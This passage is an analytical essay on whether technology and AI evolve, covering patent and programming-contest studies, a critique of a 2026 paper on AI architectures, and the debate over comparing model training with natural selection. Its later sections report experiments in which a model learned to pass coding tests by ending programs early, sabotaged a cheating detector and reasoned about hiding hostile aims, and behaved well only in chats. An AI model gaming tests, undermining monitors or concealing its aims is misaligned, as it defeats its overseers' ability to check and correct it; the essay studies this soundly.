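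Arthur and Wolfgang Polak simulated this process in 2006 with logic circuits, the building blocks of computers. Their program joined circuits at random, kept any combination that met a need on a list, and could then use that combination as a part in later circuits. It eventually produced a circuit that adds two eight-bit numbers. Such a circuit has 16 inputs and 9 outputs, and there are 2^(9 × 65,536) possible functions of that size, a number with more than 177,000 digits, so the program had no realistic chance of finding the right one directly. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* reports that the program could reach complex designs only by going through intermediate ones.

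As in Darwin's theory, the intermediate circuits had to be useful themselves. But the steps can be much larger, because a program can add a finished four-bit adder to a design as a single part.

In 2015 Hyejin Youn and colleagues studied United States patents from 1790 to 2010, using the codes the patent office assigns to the technologies in each patent. About three-quarters of the patents combined at least two codes. New codes had come to appear much more slowly, while new combinations of codes kept appearing at a nearly constant rate per patent. Patent codes are an imperfect measure because officials decide when a technology deserves its own code, and many patented inventions never reach the market.

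New components are hard to evaluate in advance because they can be combined with existing ones in so many ways. A set of 1,000 components contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Adding one more component creates 1,000 new pairs and 499,500 new groups of three. Most of these combinations will be useless, but nobody can try them all. Living things also combine (the cells of plants and animals contain the descendants of bacteria that once lived independently), so technology differs from biology in this respect only by degree.

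Elena Miu and colleagues (2018) analysed 14 years of online programming contests in which every participant could see, copy and modify everyone else's entries. Among the entries that took the lead, small changes to the previous leader (tweaks) outnumbered entries that differed greatly from it (leaps) by 16 to 1. Leaps were riskier because their results varied much more, but a few brought large gains. Entries became less diverse over time as participants concentrated on refining the best solution.

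A forecaster who assumed small steps would therefore have been right about most of the successful entries but would have missed some of the most important ones. Leaps may be more common outside the contests, because the contests lasted only days and entrants could always copy the leading entry. A company with years to work and no access to its rivals' code has more reason to start afresh.

### What artefacts lack

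The philosopher Tim Lewens accepts that technologies can meet the abstract conditions for natural selection, but in *Organisms and Artifacts* (2004) he is doubtful about how much that explains. Organisms reproduce themselves and develop from an egg through a largely shared system of inheritance, so a discovery about how fruit flies inherit traits often helps explain inheritance in mice. Artefacts don't reproduce themselves and have no such shared system. For example, a canoe builder learns from a relative, a cornet maker learns from a rival's instrument, and a chip factory follows a design file.

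Organisms also tend to develop in a way that lets one trait change without ruining the others, which Lewontin called quasi-independence. A bird's beak can get longer over the generations while its wings stay the same. Whether an artefact has this property depends on its design. This matters because, in the model by McNerney and colleagues, products with many links between components improve slowly.

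Selection arguments can still apply to technology, but a forecaster has to find out how each trade copies its designs instead of assuming that the rules of biological heredity hold.

### Extending the trend

A forecaster may not need a theory of evolution just to predict what a technology will cost in ten years. The forecaster can extend the trend in cost against cumulative production, using Wright's law, or against time, using a general form of Moore's law. (The original law concerns the number of transistors on a chip.) Béla Nagy and colleagues (2013) tested six such formulas on 62 technologies. They made forecasts using only the data available at a past date, then compared them with what happened later. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind.

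Wright's law, under which cost falls with cumulative production, is hard to tell apart from a law under which cost falls exponentially with time, because production usually grows exponentially. Suppose cumulative production grows by 25 per cent a year and cost falls by 7 per cent a year. Production then doubles every 3.1 years, and each doubling cuts the cost by 20 per cent (0.93^3.1 ≈ 0.80), so the same data fit both laws perfectly. A good fit with Wright's law is therefore only weak evidence that making more of something makes it cheaper. It is also weak evidence for the trial-and-error model, because any other process that leads to a steady fall in cost would fit as well.

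Later tests have supported forecasting from trend lines. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond (2016) modelled costs as a steady trend with random shocks and derived how large forecast errors should be over different time spans. The actual errors for 53 technologies matched these predictions well. Jing Meng and colleagues (2021) compared past forecasts for six energy technologies with their actual costs in 2019. Forecasts from Wright's and Moore's laws were more accurate than experts' judgements, although both kinds of forecast usually underestimated progress.

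There is little evidence that an evolutionary account predicts costs better than these simple formulas do. But it can help with questions the formulas don't address, such as why one technology improves faster than another, or what will happen to a trait that nobody is measuring. In the simulated token market, for example, a graph of falling token use would not have shown that accuracy was also collapsing.

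A trend line also doesn't show what would end the trend. For example, a graph of deaths in air crashes doesn't show that passengers' fear of unsafe airlines helped reduce them. An analyst who knew about this selection pressure would have a reason to expect the trend to weaken if passengers could no longer tell which airlines were safe.

### Claimed signatures of evolution in AI

*Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (Spiro, April 2026) makes a much stronger claim, arguing that the architectures (overall designs) of neural networks follow the same statistical laws as living things. Spiro thinks the possible designs and their fitness determine these laws, whether the search for designs is blind or intelligent.

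Spiro's main data are 935 ablations from 161 publications, experiments in which researchers remove or alter one part of a network and measure how its performance changes. Spiro compares these changes with the effects of mutations on an organism's fitness. The main analysis uses the 568 cases in which researchers removed a part completely. Spiro also counts new architectures each year and lists design features that several groups invented separately.

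| Quantity | AI architectures | Living things |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful changes | 68% | 45–72% |
| Beneficial changes | 13% | 1–6% |
| Shape of the distribution of harmful effects (β) | 0.65 | About 0.4 in fruit flies, 0.3 in mice, 0.2 in humans |
| Growth in the number of types | S-shaped curve with a ceiling of about 142, R² = 0.994 | Rise, peak and decline in the rate of new types |
| Separate inventions of a feature | 3–5 for each of 14 features | 3 to more than 100 |

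(A lower β means that more of the harmful effects are very small. R² measures how closely a curve fits, with 1 being perfect.)

The match is looser than the abstract suggests. Spiro says that β falls within a biological range of 0.2 to 0.6, but its value of 0.65 is above that range and well above the estimate for every animal in the table. Most of the biological data are also synthetic, because measurements of individual mutations were available for only two of the organisms and Spiro generated the rest from published summaries. Spiro then rescaled every data set to the same average and spread before comparing their shapes, which removed some of the ways they could differ.

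The figure of 13 per cent beneficial changes is also doubtful. Spiro interprets it as a measure of how much better directed search is than blind mutation. But none of the 140 ablations he collected by hand, all of them removals, was beneficial. Anthropic's Claude extracted the rest from papers automatically, so all of the roughly 74 beneficial removals must be among the 428 or so removals that Claude extracted, or about 17 per cent of them. The two sets of papers may differ, or Claude may have misread some results. Checking a random sample by hand would help to settle this.

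Even a perfect match wouldn't show that architectures evolve if designed systems show the same pattern without selection. Suppose someone designs a bicycle from scratch and we remove its parts one at a time to see how fast it goes. Losing the chain is disastrous, losing a mudguard makes little difference, and losing a heavy luggage rack makes it slightly faster. Most of the changes are harmful and a few are extreme, even though the bicycle didn't evolve. Researchers also publish ablations largely to show that the parts they added are useful, so we should expect most of the removals they report to do harm.

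Spiro raises this objection himself, with the example of removing parts from a Boeing 737. He notes that deliberate changes to ordinary software also produce a lopsided distribution with extreme values, and accepts that this shape alone could reflect modular design. He argues for evolution because the other patterns occur as well, but those patterns also have ordinary explanations.

The S-shaped curve is the easiest to check. Spiro counted 125 architectures from 2012 to 2024, or just under ten a year, and inferred that the field has reached 88 per cent of its capacity. But if a field added exactly ten architectures every year for 13 years, an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 150 would fit the running total with an R² of 0.992. A running total nearly always rises smoothly, so many curves will fit it closely, and the fit is no evidence that architectures are running out.

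Repeated invention is hard to interpret because AI researchers read each other's work. Spiro acknowledges this and calls the counts upper bounds. Even independent inventions might show only that engineers with the same problem and the same mathematics often find the same answer.

The paper makes some testable predictions. One is that new architectures will appear more and more slowly and that any future bursts will be smaller than those of 2017 and 2021. Another is that β will stay between 0.4 and 0.7, which is a weaker test because the range includes the value already measured. A better test would include a control group, such as machines or programs that someone designed in one go. If removing their parts gave the same distribution, the distribution couldn't be a signature of evolution.

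### Which features carry over

Since some comparisons with biology hold up and others fail, forecasters have to check each feature that their argument uses.

| Feature of biological evolution | Does it carry over to technology? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping what works leads to improvement | Yes, even with a single design and no rivals | Learning curves; the wheel experiments |
| Links between parts slow improvement | Probably | Patents in 27 fields |
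| Traits that matter for survival change slowly | Sometimes, but people's choices can explain it too | Polynesian canoes |
| Designs reflect both ancestry and surroundings | Yes, to a degree that differs between traits | Canoe hulls and paddles |
| Designs improve without anyone understanding them | Partly; people usually learn something as they go | Three versions of the wheel experiment |
| Lineages form a branching tree | Only where makers are fairly isolated | Cornets; Pacific languages |
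| What has died out can't return | No | Old features in later cornets |
| Complex designs need useful intermediate stages | Often, though whole designs can serve as parts | Simulated logic circuits |
| Change comes in small steps | Mostly, but leaps bring some of the largest gains | Programming contests |
| New variants arise without foresight | No; designers aim at improvements, though they often miss | Engineering practice |
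| One shared system of inheritance | No; each trade copies in its own way | Canoes, cornets and chips |
| The effects of changes follow a universal distribution | Unproven | AI ablations without a control group |

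## Comparing the training of AI models with natural selection

The best-known biological comparison in AI safety concerns a single model rather than a population of AI systems. It likens training to human evolution in order to predict the model's aims. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet people now use contraception and devote their lives to other things. If selection for one aim produced minds with other aims, training a model to be helpful might also produce a model with other aims.

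### The argument of Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give the strongest recent version in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection kept whichever genes led to more descendants.
2. Our ancestors couldn't reason about descendants, so selection gave them simpler desires that usually led to some, such as a taste for fat and sugar and a desire for sex.
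3. People later became clever enough to satisfy these desires in new ways, including sucralose, which tastes sweet but has practically no calories, and sex with contraception.
4. People now understand what selection favoured, and they still pursue the desires instead.
5. Training also keeps whatever inner workings produce good results, so it too may create desires that only go along with the results during training. A far more capable AI could satisfy them in ways its developers would hate.

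Yudkowsky explained the second step years earlier in *Thou Art Godshatter*. An early ancestor couldn't foresee that eating fatty food now would help a child survive the winter, so brains evolved to find fatty food rewarding. Heylighen calls such stand-ins "vicarious selectors", a term from the psychologist Donald Campbell. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. This works only as long as bitterness is a sign of poison.

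Soares defends the fourth step with a thought experiment in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*. Someone offers to kill you and use your atoms to spread your genes as effectively as possible. If you cared only about genetic fitness, this would be about the best offer you could get, but most people would find it abhorrent.

The economist Robin Hanson, in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), paraphrases the conclusion as the claim that knowing how a mind was selected or trained reveals little about what it will want in other circumstances. Nobody who watched our ancestors on the savannah would have predicted that their descendants would want ice cream. When the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked why the helpfulness of today's chatbots shouldn't give us hope, Soares replied that an AI that mostly does what people want during training might not do so at all once it became smarter.

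Training can remove only what affects the results during training. This is a reply to the objection, mentioned in the book's online *Resources for Chapter 4*, that training should remove wrong desires because they are a disadvantage. In human evolution, a desire for sex without children likewise did little harm to fitness before people had reliable ways to act on it.

### The two processes side by side

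Most training uses gradient descent. A formula called the loss measures how bad the model's output is, for instance how low a probability it gave to the word that actually came next in a text. The training program calculates how the loss would change if each weight were slightly larger, then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

w_new = w − η × ∂L/∂w.

Here w is a weight, L is the loss and η is a small number that sets the step size. Reinforcement learning uses similar steps to make high-scoring answers more likely.

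Natural selection has a mathematical form similar to that of gradient descent, the method used to train AI models. In Lande and Arnold's equations, the average of a trait changes by its heritable variance times the slope of fitness, so the variance acts as the step size. Both processes therefore follow the local slope without foresight. However, selection shifts the average trait of a population, while training adjusts the parameters of a single model. They also differ in how much information each step provides.

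| | Human evolution | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | A genome of about 3 billion DNA letters, which then guides the growth of a brain | The network's weights, 405 billion of them in Meta's Llama 3.1 |
| How behaviour is corrected | Indirectly, through who leaves descendants | Directly, through a calculated change to every weight |
| How often | Once per generation | About a million times in a large training run |
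| What is passed on | Genes, and separately culture | The weights from step to step; data, code and methods from model to model |
| Who sets the target | Nobody | Developers, who can change it during training |

Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise these differences themselves in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another of the book's online pages. A human genome holds about 750 megabytes, and selection adds only a few bits per generation. Llama's weights take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than a thousand times as much as the genome. They argue that this limited genetic information is one reason people are sometimes truly honest. A few genes can't encode a complete guide to when lying is safe, so making people actually care about honesty was a simpler way to make them look honest. Gradient descent can encode a vast number of separate conversational patterns, so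 it needs such shortcuts less.

Yudkowsky and Soares treat kindness similarly. *Human Values Are Contingent* suggests that our ancestors predicted one another by using their own brains as a model, which may be why we wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe. A language model also has to predict people, but its network is very different from a human brain. They compare this to predicting what drunk people will say, which doesn't require getting drunk.

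These are guesses about how human kindness arose, as they acknowledge. The wide channel can also help developers, because training can include examples of honesty in thousands of unusual situations, whereas a genome has no room for a rule about contraceptive pills. Human evolution can refute the claim that selecting for an aim always produces a mind with that aim. But if the outcome depends so heavily on the details of the process, we can't use evolution to predict how often training will fail or what aims a model will have instead.

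### Pope's objection

The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks the analogy compares the wrong things. Evolution shaped a brain that learns, and each person then learned their behaviour from their own experience. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, concludes that an ancestor on the savannah and a person today are two training runs of the same kind of system, not one trained system in two environments. A modern person likes ice cream because they have eaten it and their brain rewarded them for it, which is ordinary learning rather than a trained system behaving strangely in a new environment.

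Pope's essay is mainly about a related prediction, the "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly spread to many new areas while its good behaviour fails to keep up. Human abilities did grow much faster than human genes changed, and Pope explains this by counting updates. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while selection adjusts the genome once. In most animals, nearly all of that learning is lost when the animal dies. Human culture began to preserve some of it, and if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture still advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

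Pope says that to repeat what happened in human evolution, developers would have to build a learning process inside the AI that ignores human aims, give it billions of times more optimising power than the training around it, and leave it unsupervised. He compares evolution to a car company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, a problem other carmakers can avoid without studying that company.

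The objection is right about the mechanism, and it removes most of the support that evolution seemed to give to a sudden leap. But defenders of the analogy have a good answer about goals. They imagine that someone designed the human brain on purpose. The designer wants people to leave many descendants but can't build that wish into a brain directly, so she makes food, sex and status rewarding, and people still invent contraception. Developers are in the same position whenever they want honesty but reward high ratings from users. Pope's objection doesn't apply to this version because it compares training with learning during a person's lifetime, which he considers more informative than evolution. But it is now an argument about badly chosen rewards, and developers can correct a reward when they see what it leads to.

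Pope goes too far when he says that evolution therefore has no place in forecasts of AI development, even as an illustration, because a single case can refute a general rule whatever mechanism produced that case. His objection could also weaken as AI changes. A commenter in *Natural selection vs gradient descent* expects that future systems may do much of their learning after the main training, which might make evolution the better comparison. An agent that keeps notes and rewrites its own prompt between training runs is a small step in that direction, though still very far from a ratio of a billion updates to one.

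Pope considers it riskier for AI systems to refine their own training data than to help with AI research in general, because the feedback could move them away from human values. He expects existing safety methods to keep working after most technical advances. He lists eight methods and eleven advances, and expects no catastrophic conflict in any of the 88 pairs. He proposes testing randomly chosen pairs, which would give more reliable evidence than either side's interpretation of prehistory.

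### Sotala's objection

The writer Kaj Sotala questions whether evolution selects for fitness. Suppose a breeder has 100 moths, and 60 per cent of their copies of a colour gene are the light version. The breeder lets all 36 of the lightest moths breed, along with 36 of the 48 intermediate ones and 8 of the 16 dark ones. If each breeding moth contributes equally, the light version rises to 67.5 per cent in the next generation, so it has the higher fitness. But the breeder was selecting for light moths, and fitness only measures how strongly the breeder favoured them.

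In nature, the favoured trait keeps changing. Soot from English factories made dark moths harder for birds to see, but light moths regained the advantage when the air became cleaner. Sotala concludes that selection gave people different desires at different times, and that people still have a mixture of them. Limiting the number of children isn't new. One study of the Ayoreo, a foraging people in Bolivia, recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births. Most people today still want children and look after them. If an AI resembles us in this respect, training it to care about people might give it a lasting concern for them.

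Defenders answer that selection each time favoured the colour that helped moths survive and reproduce, so survival and reproduction are a more natural description of what it was selecting for than any particular colour. Similarly, in AI training, a program that learns Go by playing against improving copies of itself has to abandon tactics that used to win, although the aim of winning stays the same.

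They also point out that old desires can produce completely new behaviour. People have always feared disease, and in the twentieth century this fear led to a vaccination campaign that eradicated smallpox. An AI could likewise keep the desires it had in training but do things nobody saw it do there. Sotala accepts this weaker claim but rejects the stronger one, that human history gives us reason to expect an AI's behaviour to become unrecognisable compared with its intended goal.

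Sotala is right to reject the stronger claim, though the dispute over whether fitness was the "target" is partly about what that word means. His optimism also overlooks that selection could favour care for children directly, because it affected how many of them survived, while developers can reward only the signs of care they can observe.

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* goes further and argues that evolution succeeded by the standard of genetic fitness, because human intelligence produced billions of copies of human genes. If intelligence usually reduced fitness, we might expect to find the ruins of intelligent species that stopped reproducing, and we don't. This counts against calling humans a total failure of selection, but one successful species is a small sample, and reliable contraception is only a few generations old. South Korea's fertility rate in 2024 was about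 0.75 births per woman, while a stable population needs roughly 2.1. If that rate continued without migration, each generation would be about 36 per cent as large as the last, and the third would be under 5 per cent of the size of today's. Selection might reverse the trend before then, as Ellen expects, so the record can't yet settle whether evolution succeeded.

Breeding may be a better comparison than natural selection, because developers, like breeders, choose what to reward. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano suggested in 2022 that if friendly and intelligent people carefully bred a species for friendliness, the breeding would plausibly work until the animals were far more capable than people are now. This is plausible as long as the breeders can tell real friendliness from imitation.

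### Experiments on what models learn

Researchers can now study how trained aims generalise without relying on animals. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the far end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It had learned to play the game well, but not to seek the coin. Placing the coin elsewhere in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

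Examples in which two goals conflict help because they let training correct a model that pursues the wrong one. Suppose honesty and pleasing the user call for different answers in 2 per cent of ten million training conversations. Training then has 200,000 chances to favour honesty, but only if the graders can recognise the honest answer. Otherwise, it may even reward the wrong answer. Natural selection had no such chances to shape our ancestors' response to modern contraception, because they never encountered it.

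Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a more worrying result in November 2025, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They started with a pretrained model and told it how to cheat on programming tests, either in extra training documents or in a prompt. One trick was a command that ends the program early, so the test appears to have passed. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because these tricks worked on them.

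The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in ways that no one had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a cheating detector, it tried to sabotage the detector in 12 per cent of attempts. When they asked about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about hiding hostile aims behind a friendly answer. Standard safety training on chat-like prompts made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

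In another version, the training instructions allowed cheating. The model still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. This is probably because, in the human writing a model learns from, people who cheat against the rules are often dishonest in other ways, while doing something the rules allow doesn't imply bad character. This fits the evidence that harmful fine-tuning redirects a mechanism the model already uses for villains in stories.

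The researchers supplied the tricks and picked tasks where they worked, so the percentages don't measure how often ordinary training goes wrong. But the study supports Yudkowsky and Soares's general warning better than the example of contraception does, because it used real training methods and a model that had scored well. The model's good behaviour in chats is especially relevant, because a developer who tested only chats would have thought the problem was solved.

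It fits their analogy less well in other respects. The new behaviour was a recognisable kind of human wrongdoing, whereas the analogy leads us to expect strange tastes that nobody could have guessed. Changing the instructions also changed what the model learned from much the same rewarded behaviour. Natural selection has nothing like these instructions, because a genome cannot be told why a trait is favoured. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a much more capable model might generalise differently, which no experiment on today's models can rule out.

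In January 2026, *Nature* published a new version of the insecure-code research by Betley and colleagues, which reported misaligned answers in up to half of cases for some models, so the effect wasn't limited to GPT-4o. *The Hot Mess of AI*, by Alexander Hägele and colleagues, came out the same month and examined whether models fail consistently, as they would if they were pursuing a wrong goal, or differently each time. They ran the same tasks repeatedly and separated the errors into a consistent part and a random part. The random share grew as models spent longer reasoning and acting. This counts against treating every failure as a sign of a hidden aim. But most of the tasks had a correct answer, so the results are weaker evidence of what a model would do if it had power and a choice of aims.

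### What remains of the analogy

One respondent in *Natural selection vs gradient descent* states the lesson without biology: a model trained on a reward will not necessarily have the goal of maximising that reward, or even know what the reward is. Evolution is a good example of this, but people who find it misleading can use the coin experiment, which is simpler, or the Anthropic study, which is closer to the systems in question.

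Human evolution is weaker evidence for the stronger conclusions. It can't show that a model's aims will usually be far from what its developers intended, because it is a single case and differed from training in nearly every respect that might affect the answer. In the dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, a character asks why anyone would declare the problem intractable because of a comparison with evolution, when the problem seems to depend on detailed knowledge of how networks train. This objection is strong where experiments are possible, but they aren't yet possible for an AI much more capable than the people testing it, which is the case that most concerns Yudkowsky and Soares. The analogy still gives a reason for caution in that case, though not a probability, because human minds gained new powers and used them in ways their origins didn't suggest.

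### Whether deployed systems literally evolve

Gradient descent differs from natural selection in that it repeatedly adjusts one set of weights, without needing a population or variants that have offspring. A company that trains several versions and keeps the best is literally selecting among them, but it could train just one. Even completely refuting the analogy between training and natural selection would not settle whether AI systems evolve after release.

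In a remark quoted by Boudry and Friederich, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever warned that if people don't program advanced AI correctly, natural selection "will favor those systems that prioritize their own survival above all else". This is a literal claim about which systems last, so Pope's distinction between genes and learning brains doesn't answer it. Showing that gradient descent is a better algorithm than evolution doesn't answer it either. As *Evolution is dumb and slow, right?* points out, an algorithm runs inside a machine, whereas evolution is a physical process that isn't confined to the machine's code.

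In the simulated market, prompts evolved while the model's weights stayed the same, so selection can occur without training. Training could also give a single model a dangerous aim, and that model could do great harm without ever being copied. To judge the risk from selection, we need to know which prompts or models leave successors, while judging the risk from training means testing what one model does in situations its training didn't cover.
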